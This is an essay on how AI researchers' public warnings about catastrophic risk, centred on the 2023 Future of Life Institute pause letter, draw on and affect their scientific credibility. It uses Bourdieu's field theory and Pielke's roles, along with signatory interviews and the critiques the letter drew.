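# Scientists' Public Warnings About AI Risk and the Credibility of the Field

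## What does it mean to turn scientific standing into political voice?

Since 2023, artificial intelligence researchers have repeatedly warned in public that the technology they build could do catastrophic harm, and have asked governments to act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk, published an open letter (the pause letter) whose signatories wanted a six-month halt in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, with many signatories. Other scientists have worked more quietly. An international group chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence on advanced AI, and Chinese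 and Western researchers have met privately and issued joint statements.

These are all interventions, meaning public acts by which scientists try to influence political decisions. The scientists are unelected, and few hold public office. They rely on reputations they earned in laboratories and at conferences, mostly for work that had nothing to do with politics. Does such a reputation carry over to politics, and what happens to it after a scientist uses it this way? The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) spent much of his career on a general form of this problem, and his vocabulary is useful even where his answers are doubtful.

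### Fields and scientific capital

Bourdieu pictured modern societies as sets of partly separate social worlds, which he called fields. Physics, law and literature are examples. Each has its own stakes, rules and rewards, and the people inside care intensely about things that don't interest outsiders. AI research is a field in this sense. Someone can spend a year reducing an error rate by a few points, present the result at NeurIPS (one of the main annual conferences), and gain a standing among other researchers that people outside the field would struggle to understand.

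A field is autonomous to the degree that it judges work by its own standards rather than those of money, the state or the press. *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (Bourdieu, 1991) argues that science gains this autonomy through competition. Scientists' rivals judge their work and have both the skill and the motive to find its faults, so scientists can prevail only with arguments and evidence that their rivals also have to accept. On this view, science can work without scientists being especially virtuous, as long as they have such rivals. In AI, for example, NeurIPS referees assess papers without seeing who wrote them, so an unknown student can in principle beat a famous laboratory.

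Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which outside powers shape what counts as good work. It is commercial when the power is business. When OpenAI released GPT-4, its technical report omitted the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. Rivals therefore could not check how OpenAI had got its results. Because the same field was also using blind review at NeurIPS in those years, it would be too simple to call AI research either autonomous or captured.

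Bourdieu divided scientific capital, the standing that a scientist accumulates, into two kinds. The first is recognition by peers for specific successes, above all for solving problems that the field regards as real. The second is authority that an institution delegates through a post, a budget or a say in who gets hired. In a lecture a few years later, *Social uses of science*, Bourdieu (1997) matched these to two forms of power that confront each other in every scientific field. Bengio has plenty of both kinds of capital. His peers recognised his work on deep learning with the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which he shared with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He also gained institutional authority by founding Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, and running it for years.

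In practice, scientific recognition and institutional power are hard to separate. Recognition leads over time to posts, and people who hold posts can use them to hold off newer work. Colleagues also read a paper differently when they know where it comes from. Bourdieu thought this mixing increases as a field loses autonomy, until people who only control institutions can speak with what sounds like scientific authority. This matters for public warnings because a newspaper reader who sees the words "leading AI scientist" cannot tell whether they refer to results that rivals have tried and failed to refute, or to a senior job at a company.

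### The two-dimensional intellectual

Conversion is the use of standing earned in one field to gain influence in another. Bourdieu's fullest statement on how it should work for writers and scientists is the postscript to his 1992 book *The Rules of Art*, translated into Spanish as *Por un corporativismo de lo universal* (Bourdieu, 1994). In it, he calls the intellectual a two-dimensional figure, defined by two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The person must hold a specific authority conferred by an autonomous world, one independent of religious, political and economic powers, and must respect that world's laws. The person must also use this authority in political struggles. A mathematician who stays out of politics is therefore not an intellectual in this sense, and neither is a lobbyist who has a doctorate but lacks the specific authority.

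Bourdieu regarded the combination as unstable, and had grounds for this in French history. The *philosophes* of the eighteenth century were deeply involved in public affairs. The young Romantics of the 1820s, who blamed them for the Terror, withdrew from politics, then returned when the restored monarchy threatened their own independence. After the failed revolution of 1848, Flaubert and his generation withdrew again, this time into art for art's sake, and accepted only each other as judges. Anyone who holds the combined position can slip back into being only a "pure" scientist or only a political actor, a category in which Bourdieu includes journalists, politicians and, more surprisingly, experts.

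Bourdieu argued that autonomy and political engagement reinforce each other, although most people assume that scientists must choose between independence and influence. He reasoned roughly that scientists in politics command no votes or money, so any weight they carry must come from the belief that they answer to something other than power. The more independent their field is, the better founded that belief is. Scientists who strengthen their field's autonomy therefore also gain political influence, while those who let companies or ministries help judge their work lose both.

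The argument is attractive, but Bourdieu says at the outset that the postscript is normative, a programme for collective action by intellectuals. It relies on historical examples, mainly that of one man.

### Zola and the Dreyfus affair

In 1894 a French court martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany. He was innocent, and senior officers protected the verdict even after evidence against it emerged. In January 1898 the novelist Émile Zola published "J'accuse", an open letter to the president of the Republic that accused the officers by name. Writers, scholars and scientists signed petitions in his support. Eyal and Buchholz (2010) point out in *From the Sociology of Intellectuals to the Sociology of Interventions* that the word "intellectuals" came into use during this dispute, as a rallying call for one side.

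Zola is an odd champion of autonomy because he was the best-selling author France had yet seen, at a time when serious writers took large sales as a sign of vulgarity (Speller, 2011, *Bourdieu and Literature*). Bourdieu argues that Zola had protected his reputation in several ways. He tied his theory of the novel to the experimental method of the physiologist Claude Bernard, and so borrowed the dignity of science. He defended the painter Manet, and with him the freedom of artists generally. He also kept his narrator's literary language well apart from the speech of his working-class characters. Speller adds that these measures might not have saved Zola's standing among writers if he had not intervened in the Dreyfus affair.

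The historian François Guizot and the poet Alphonse de Lamartine had gone into politics before Zola, but they became politicians. Zola ran for nothing and joined no government. He spoke as a writer, putting truth and justice, which he took to be the values of his own world, above patriotism and reasons of state. On Speller's reading of Bourdieu, Zola's intervention depended on the autonomy that Flaubert's generation had built up in its isolation. It also added to that autonomy by showing that a writer could defy the army on principle and owe nothing to any party.

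Zola's letter ruined him at first. A court convicted him of libel, the nationalist press attacked his reputation, and he fled to England. But the letter helped turn public opinion, and by the time the army reinstated Dreyfus in 1906, nearly four years after Zola's death, Zola was widely seen as a hero of integrity. Speaking out appeared to have destroyed his credibility in the summer of 1898, but to have strengthened it by 1906. Reactions also depended on the audience, since officials prosecuted him while many fellow writers and a good number of scientists supported him.

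Bourdieu probably draws too much from the single case of Zola. Zola is the intellectual everyone remembers because his side won. His letter also appeared during a general crisis. In its account of Bourdieu's theory of change, *Pierre Bourdieu on social transformation* (Fowler, 2020) stresses that conflicts in the army, the law and literature had become synchronized, so that a disruption in one field affected the others. An equally courageous letter in a quiet year might have had no lasting effect.

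The AI case also differs from Zola's in two ways that affect whether the model transfers. First, Zola had no special knowledge of military espionage, and his authority was moral, that of someone with nothing to gain. AI researchers warn about their own subject, often about systems that they or their former students have built, so they can claim expertise that Zola could not, but they can less easily claim to be bystanders. Second, Zola made accusations about past events, which documents could confirm and eventually did. A warning about a future catastrophe cannot be vindicated in the same way, because if governments heed it and no catastrophe happens, sceptics can say that none was ever going to happen.

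Zola, Bourdieu's own model of the intellectual, was rich from book sales, so commercial income alone cannot disqualify a scientist from speaking with authority. The source of the income matters. Zola's money came from thousands of readers, and the generals he accused had no control over it. A researcher employed by the company whose products are under discussion is in a different position, because that company controls the researcher's salary.

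### Is authority something one spends?

People often talk about reputation as if it were money. A scientist "spends credibility" on a cause, and should therefore save it for the causes that matter. Bourdieu's term "capital" invites this comparison. In "The Forms of Capital", he also borrows a principle of conservation from physics, under which a gain in one area requires a loss in another, and every conversion between kinds of capital loses something. Taken literally, this means that a scientist who gains political influence must lose something else. But by Bourdieu's own account, Zola had more standing among writers after the Dreyfus affair than before it.

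The two positions can be brought closer together. In the essay, labour-time is the common measure of all these exchanges, so conversion may use up hours rather than esteem. A researcher who gives two years to hearings and interviews writes fewer papers, and peer recognition then fades slowly, even if no colleague disapproves of the campaign. Time also matters because, as Speller explains, Bourdieu sees an artist's standing as similar to credit, which is repaid late and only to people who do not seem to be seeking repayment. Zola's exile was a heavy and visible sacrifice, which later helped make him believable.

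Even so, the comparison with money is poor. Spending money reduces what its owner has left, whoever is watching, whereas credibility exists only in an audience's judgement. An audience that sees someone use their credibility may think less of that person, think more of them, or keep the same opinion. The essay also deals mainly with wealth, schooling and social connections, and it does not establish that scientific standing behaves the same way when scientists take it into politics.

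The essay does add an account of how a spokesperson affects the rest of the group. Bourdieu observes that a spokesperson commits the capital of the whole group, so groups regulate who may speak for them and expel members who embarrass them. AI research has no body that appoints the people who sign open letters as AI scientists or that can expel them. If a warning turns out to look foolish, colleagues who never signed it will lose some credibility too, just as they will share in any credibility a warning gains.

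### Three predictions

When scientists use their authority politically, they might deplete it, leave it intact or increase it. Each outcome is plausible and has a mechanism that could produce it.

Political advocacy may use up scientists' standing if listeners stop seeing them as people who report how things are and start seeing them as people who want something. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* raises this worry about climate scientists, whose growing political visibility may undermine their authority and legitimacy. It also raises the counterargument that scientists may have a duty to press for action anyway if they believe inaction endangers society. Even if evidence showed that speaking out reduced their standing, scientists would still have to decide whether the cause justified the loss.

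Scientists who intervene in politics might keep their authority because people go on trusting a chemist's chemistry whatever they think of the chemist's politics. Their reputations might also survive because public interventions get so little scrutiny. The American judge Richard Posner studied public intellectuals as a market and found almost no quality control in it. As Eyal and Buchholz summarise him, getting in is easy, hardly anyone checks predictions afterwards, and a false one has no real consequences for its author.

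Bourdieu predicts that political intervention should increase scientists' standing if their authority rests on an autonomous field, while those who depend on outside powers should gain less or lose standing. This condition makes his theory easier to test, because it implies that signatories of the same letter should fare differently depending on, for instance, whether a university or a company employs them. But it also allows his followers to explain away an intervention that backfires by saying afterwards that the scientists were never truly autonomous. A fair test therefore requires assessing the scientists' autonomy before the outcome is known, using facts such as who employs them and who can stop them publishing.

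Credibility is a particular audience's readiness to believe what scientists say, and at least three audiences here judge it differently. Fellow researchers can examine the claims, but the public mostly cannot and relies on signs such as titles, employers and apparent motives. Officials have their own advisers, and more of them than in the past. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the growth of technical staff in government and the number of competing voices have drowned out the individual scientist. The evidence that would support each prediction therefore differs by audience.

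| | Fellow researchers | The public | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use consumes authority | Peers rate signatories' new work below that of comparable colleagues who stayed out; fewer eminent people sign the next appeal | Trust in AI scientists falls after appeals; people who read an appeal trust its author less than people who read none | Requests for advice dry up; officials treat signatories as one more lobby |
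| Use leaves it intact | Reviewers and prize committees treat signatories as before, even while colleagues quarrel over the letter | Trust in the scientists stays level, whatever people think of the policy they asked for | Access follows posts and expertise; having signed makes no difference |
| Use increases authority | Colleagues who had dismissed the risk begin to work on it and give weight to those who spoke early | Trust rises, most of all in scientists who spoke against their own interests | Officials give scientists formal roles and act sooner on their next warning |

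The three columns need not agree. A letter could lose its signatories the respect of colleagues who think it unscientific but win them a hearing with ministers. Experiments on advocacy can settle part of the middle column, since researchers can randomly assign who reads an appeal. The outer columns are harder to test. Eminent people are more likely to be asked to sign, so their later success is weak evidence that signing helped them. An invitation to testify is evidence that officials have noticed a scientist, but not that they believe what the scientist says. Zola's case also shows that the effect can reverse over eight years.

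### Studying interventions instead of intellectuals

Some sociologists think Bourdieu starts in the wrong place. Eyal and Buchholz argue that for most of the twentieth century, the study of intellectuals centered on who intellectuals are and whom they really serve, a question they find worn out. Bourdieu's notion of autonomy is subtler than the old accusations of betrayal, but in their view it raises the same worry about the whole field. They propose to study the intervention itself, the process by which knowledge comes to count in public affairs. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who contrasted the "universal" intellectual of Zola's type with the "specific" one, an expert who enters politics from narrow technical work.

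On this view, the manifesto and the signed petition are one genre of intervention among many, and not obviously a strong one. Eyal and Buchholz contrast Paul Krugman, who comments on markets as a columnist, with Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, who changed how a market worked by devising a formula for pricing options that traders adopted. They also cite a French association of people with muscular dystrophy, whose members started with no scientific standing and gained a real say in research on the disease by working alongside specialists. In both cases the work took place between the worlds of ideas and politics, without an eminent person crossing from one to the other. *Plugging into the Body of the Leviathan* broadens the programme further to include the targets of interventions as well as the agencies and methods behind them.

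Bourdieu would judge an open letter by how its signatories gained their authority and whether they are free of the powers they address. Eyal and Buchholz would treat the signatories as one component among several, alongside the people who drafted the letter, the organisation that hosted it and collected the names, and the journalists who decided it was news. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" in the pause letter also mattered, because it turned a vague unease into a threshold that an official could at least try to apply. Eyal and Buchholz would also ask whether any government office was ready to take the letter up. An office might take up a technical standard written by unknown people but not a letter signed by every Turing Award winner.

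This approach explains why so many letters from distinguished people lead nowhere, which Bourdieu's approach explains badly. But if the power to intervene is spread over a network of people, organisations and documents, it becomes hard to say whose credibility is at stake when things go wrong, and for working scientists that is the pressing question. The two approaches are also hard to combine, because zones with blurred edges do not fit easily with Bourdieu's bounded fields, as Eyal and Buchholz concede. The French sociologist Gisèle Sapiro, whose work they review, partly bridges the two by keeping the fields and using them to explain the form that interventions take. In her account, people with a great deal of symbolic capital tend to act alone, while specialists tend to act through organised bodies and appeal to their expertise. In AI, a Turing Award winner can be heard by giving an interview,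 without the list of co-signatories that a doctoral student needs.

### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, considers scientific advice from the perspective of the people who receive it. His book *The Honest Broker* describes four idealized roles that a scientist can take in policy, which he has since restated in *SERIES*, a set of newsletter posts. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that anyone stays out completely. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow their choice, often to a single option. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen it, much as a travel website lists the available flights without recommending one.

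In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, Pielke imagined himself as a visitor asking where to eat. A pure scientist gives him the government's guide to healthy diets. An arbiter, asked about lobster by the water, names the three or four places that serve it. An advocate sends him to McDonald's, and he wonders whether the advocate owns shares in the company.

The roles rest on different ideas of democracy. A review in American Scientist explains that Pielke names one idea after James Madison and the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the first, politics is a contest of interests in which scientists compete like anybody else, while in the second, experts should set out the options so that others can choose. Pielke leaves the choice of role to scientists and considers advocacy honourable and common, but he objects to stealth advocacy, where someone argues for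 a policy while claiming only to report the science. He has made that charge against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many scientists would call a model of restraint.

By this definition the pause letter was issue advocacy, since its signatories wanted a specific policy. That is not a criticism if they presented the pause as their own judgement. It would be if they implied that the science required it, because evidence that a technology is dangerous does not settle whether to pause it, license it, tax it or speed up research on making it safe. Bourdieu did not make this distinction. He thought the purpose of intellectuals was to bring the values of an autonomous world into political fights, and he would have found it strange for them to use their hard-won independence to offer a neutral list of options.

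Pielke and Bourdieu disagree most sharply over committees. Pielke holds that authoritative committees with good connections to policymakers are best placed to do arbitration and honest brokering, because any individual has blind spots, but that they risk their legitimacy when they drift into advocacy. Bourdieu distrusted official commissions and thought they tended to standardise research. He also counted becoming an expert, like becoming a politician, among the ways an intellectual can go wrong. A scientist who leaves a letter-writing campaign to join a government panel is therefore in a safer position on Pielke's account, but on Bourdieu's may have given up the independence that made the advice valuable.

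One weakness of Pielke's scheme is that it may be impossible for anyone to be an honest broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's objection that no expert has the time, information or value-free vantage point to work out what the public interest requires. Lindblom preferred "thoughtful partisanship", in which analysts admit that they have taken a side and remain careful with the evidence. An open letter can meet that standard fairly easily if its signatories know which side they have taken. Under Pielke's test, too, whether a letter counts as open advocacy for a policy depends on whether its signatories wanted that policy, which a list of names cannot show.

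## What did the signatories of the 2023 pause letter think they were endorsing?

For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the pause letter's earliest signatories why they had signed. Hardly any had expected a pause, and several thought that a pause was the wrong thing to ask for. It is hard to call the letter open advocacy by Pielke's test, because some signatories did not want the policy it proposed.

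### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, although most readers first saw it the following week. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI experts, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign.

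The letter called for the pause to begin immediately at every AI laboratory and last at least six months. It had to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies, and if they would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm.

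"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, citing twelve works in support. It said that laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It asked, rhetorically, whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, risk losing control of our civilisation, or let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. The letter said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and that nobody should develop powerful systems until people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the letter said that this point had come.

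Anyone who signed was therefore endorsing a moratorium and a set of fears about machine minds, as well as a general plea for caution.

### Collecting and counting the names

In the weeks before publication, the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures. Everyone else could sign through a web form. Someone shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended, and pranksters began entering other people's names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported false entries for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute deleted fake signatures from Altman and Bill Gates and said it had tightened its checks. Gorrell noticed in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name then reappeared and that the rapper Ja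 Rule's name was also listed.

Staff stopped displaying new names while they caught up, and told readers that they had directly verified the names near the top of the list. The Future of Life Institute now says it checks signatures on its letters at two levels. Every published name passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. For "verified" names, staff have also contacted the person or found a public declaration. The checks came too late for several people working in AI, who told Gorrell privately that they didn't trust any of the list. On LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write, one commenter under *FLI open letter* pointed out that LeCun had already heard about his false signature, so most of the reputational damage was done.

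Accounts of the number of signatures differ by a factor of almost fifty. Gorrell saw about 1,100 names, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on Friday 31 March. The institute's newsletter of the same date, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), reported over 30,000, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 within two months. The institute's page for the letter and its index of *FLI Open Letters* both give 31,810, so that is the figure to use. The early numbers are probably low because staff had displayed only some of the names. The highest may include submissions that never passed the checks, though nobody involved has explained the gap.

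### Thirty-seven answers

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for an MIT course in the spring of 2023, and it has not been peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they thought messages from an MIT address were more likely to reach them. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two online forms. The participants ranged from Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning who later shared a Turing Award for it, to law professors and company heads. All of the interviewees read and approved how the students had represented them.

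The students admit to an exceptionally small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they contacted didn't reply, and those who did make up roughly one in 860 of the published signatories, too few for percentages to be meaningful. The study also includes no researchers who wanted caution but refused to sign. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when no laboratory had paused, so signatories who said they had never expected a pause may have been influenced by hindsight, a problem the students don't mention. The study is still useful because it drew on early signatories, whose reputations had helped make the letter famous.

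Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Most did not believe the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director at an AI institute of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

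Other signatories did agree with the letter, to varying degrees. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it particularly wise to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, wanted to go further than the letter. He did not think systems more powerful than GPT-4 were safe to develop at all, and argued that even a 1% chance of human extinction should rule them out. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, held a view near the middle of the group. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that he had weighed it up and on average it matched his beliefs.

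Most of their worries were about things that were already happening or seemed close. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings, and Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, was angry about the Kenyan moderators who screened disturbing material for Meta for low pay and without psychological support. He also thought that companies were releasing products they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering". Barto made the same complaint, saying that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just put one up and let the public try it. All of the signatories the students heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

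### Whom they wanted to reach

Some signed to help the developers, whom they saw as rivals that could not risk slowing down alone. Reiner thought the letter would give "some cover" to any company that wanted to be careful. The institute similarly argued that a pause by all the laboratories would relieve the competitive pressure on each. Perilli disagreed. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can compete with humans at almost any task, would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way.

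Others had regulators in mind. Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was encouraged by how fast the Biden administration was moving. He expected it to "probably mess it up" but still preferred that to doing nothing.

The third audience was the public. Baeza-Yates, who disagreed with the letter's request and its reasons, saw that its famous signatories gave it a chance of public impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders called AI too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed.

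Signatories need to do little to follow up on public attention, but a regulator who takes the letter literally will want to know how a pause should work and who should enforce it. If the regulator asks Baeza-Yates, he will have to explain that he did not think a pause was the right request.

### "Pay attention" or "I believe this"?

A newspaper reader could not have known any of this, because the Future of Life Institute published the names under the whole text, without the signatories' comments or reservations. Even Bengio's own institute, Mila, told readers in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the signatories were asking laboratories for an immediate halt. Struckman and Kupiec observe that public discussion focused on a few celebrities and treated most of the other signatories as generic "letter supporters". Two months after the pause letter, Meyer (2023),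 in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, described it to Fortune's readers as the one that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other "tech luminaries" had signed.

Vardi, a distinguished computer scientist, told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that the task was to deal with present dangers. The letter he signed includes a passage about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, so a reader who finds his name further down the list could reasonably infer that he considers this a serious prospect and wants a moratorium because of it. In Bourdieu's terms, he was converting scientific capital into political attention, while the drafters chose which claims his capital would support. Scientists therefore seemed to agree on the most alarming claims more widely than they did. If those claims turn out to be wrong, people will remember Vardi as having made them.

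One commenter in the LessWrong thread refused to sign because the letter called for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the commenter did not believe that any existed. The commenter reasoned that if the companies paused and then announced such protocols, they could fairly ask why a signatory who thought none existed had signed, and would have grounds "not [to] trust me again to mean the things I say publicly". Another participant replied that "at least" six months could mean an indefinite pause, which the commenter accepted while keeping other doubts. Someone else argued that the benefit would come from headlines reporting that industry leaders agreed, rather than from the pause.

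Defenders of the letter can reply that every joint text is a compromise, and that scientists would never publish one together if they waited for a text they all fully believed. The institute made this argument, writing that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. The argument holds for Rosman and for Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who found the letter imperfect but right in spirit. It is stronger for Bengio, because the drafters had consulted him and he defended the six-month break at a press conference.

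Compromise doesn't explain why Vardi or Baeza-Yates signed. People who compromise on a text usually bargain over it, and each accepts some wording they dislike in order to keep what matters to them. Most of the pause letter's signatories could only sign it as written or decline. Vardi and Baeza-Yates also disagreed with its main request, the pause, which is the first word of the title. Signing in the hope of getting a milder measure may be shrewd, but readers can't tell from the signature what the signatory wants.

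The institute added to the confusion about what a signature meant. Its newsletter of 31 March invited readers to sign "if you agree with us", but its FAQs, dated the same day, allowed for people who agreed only in part. The newsletter also summed up the key message as societies needing time to adapt, which nearly everyone in Struckman and Kupiec's study could probably have signed without reservations. Alternatively, the institute could have printed a line of explanation beside each name. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, explained on Twitter that he had signed but did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The Center for AI Safety reduced the problem with its extinction statement in May by asking people to sign only one sentence.

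### The objections of those it cited

The drafters also used footnotes to draw on the authority of people who had not agreed to this. The first source they listed for the opening claim was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of ever larger language models. Bender complained on Twitter that the letter misused their research. She wrote that the risks in the paper were about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, and had never been about AI becoming "too powerful".

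The four published a joint response on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarised their position in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, saying that the harms are already here and come from people and companies deploying the systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They regarded the Future of Life Institute as longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and were not surprised by its letter. But in a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they were dismayed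 by how many computing professionals had signed.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to seeing her work in the footnotes. She had argued that present-day AI could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, replied that citing people meant claiming only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. That rule is fair, but the drafters broke it by citing Bender's paper for a sentence about systems with human-competitive intelligence, which she said the paper was not about. Other cited authors did not object. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter, and two of the twelve cited works were books by Russell and Tegmark.

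Mitchell also told Reuters that she thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, of whom Musk was the best known. His foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and then left on bad terms. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people suspected a plot against a competitor, and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that it was also unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute proposed measuring power by the total computation used in training, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's details secret, so outsiders could only estimate the threshold.

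### Kapoor and Narayanan's critique

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed with the letter's drafters that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks. But in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they argued that the drafters had in each case chosen a speculative danger over one that was already hurting people. They doubted that language models would cause a flood of propaganda, because disinformation is easy to write but hard to distribute. They worried more about people relying on text that merely sounds right, and cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool. They expected companies to gain power over workers, whereas the drafters had asked about the end of all jobs. On safety, they pointed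 to chatbots that leaked confidential details and to the danger of hackers taking over AI assistants.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accused the drafters of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates what its target can do. The drafters had relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this flattered the companies and gave them a reason to withhold their models from outside researchers, who were needed to find security flaws. They also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons and human cloning, because language models are far cheaper and the knowledge of how to build them was already widespread. A compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate each application through product safety and consumer protection.

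In its FAQs, the institute said that it was also concerned about present harms. It listed rules it had supported to limit them, including the EU's AI Act, and saw no conflict between work on present harms and work on AGI. It admitted that it might be wrong about AGI, but argued that the implications were profound if it was right. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for a pause. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them.

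AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the complaint that the drafters took future machines too seriously looks weaker than it did in 2023. The critics had the better argument on containment. The institute answered that a pause would affect only the very few developers able to train the largest models. That is true at any given moment, but more developers can reach the same level as costs fall.

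Struckman and Kupiec's interviews show that some signatories shared the critics' concern about present harms, so the letter did not divide people who feared future machines from people who cared about present harms. Winfield's anger about the Kenyan moderators was close to Gebru's, who complained on Twitter that the drafters had overlooked badly paid African workers left with trauma. A researcher who had spent five or six years analysing language models gave Shani Murray, a writer at the University of California, Irvine, a reason for not signing that several signatories would have agreed with. He thought that the real danger lay in models just intelligent enough for companies to deploy widely but less reliable than they seem, and that the letter neglected concrete problems like this.

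### The six months and afterwards

None of the leading companies announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so the company most directly affected may have had no training run to stop. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in July Musk, the most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI. Reiner had told the students that he thought developers had slowed down, but conceded that it was impossible to know. But a year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

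The letter was much more successful at getting officials' attention. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), another institute newsletter, listed the early results. The letter prompted twelve members of the European Parliament to call for a global summit and specific rules on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). The leaders of three international standards bodies cited it, and a US Senate subcommittee discussed it at a hearing on AI in defence. Aguirre added larger events from the first year: President Biden's executive order on AI, the summit at Bletchley Park in England and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He did not show that the letter caused them, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter. Still, the letter got the attention from politicians that many of the interviewees had hoped for.

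Aguirre welcomed the new regulation but thought that the technology had advanced faster, and he considered the letter's proposals more urgent than ever. He had also given up on voluntary restraint. In 2023 the institute had addressed the laboratories first and governments only as a fallback, but Aguirre now appealed to lawmakers and wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". Struckman and Kupiec praised the institute for making a concrete proposal, because the proposal had brought together people with very different worries.

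Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published shortly after Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, recalls that in 2023 senators of both parties seemed to take seriously Altman's idea of an agency to license AI models. Sceptics of existential risk took longer to gain influence, perhaps because few people outside the AI safety community had paid attention to the subject before ChatGPT, but their arguments were winning more support by late 2024.

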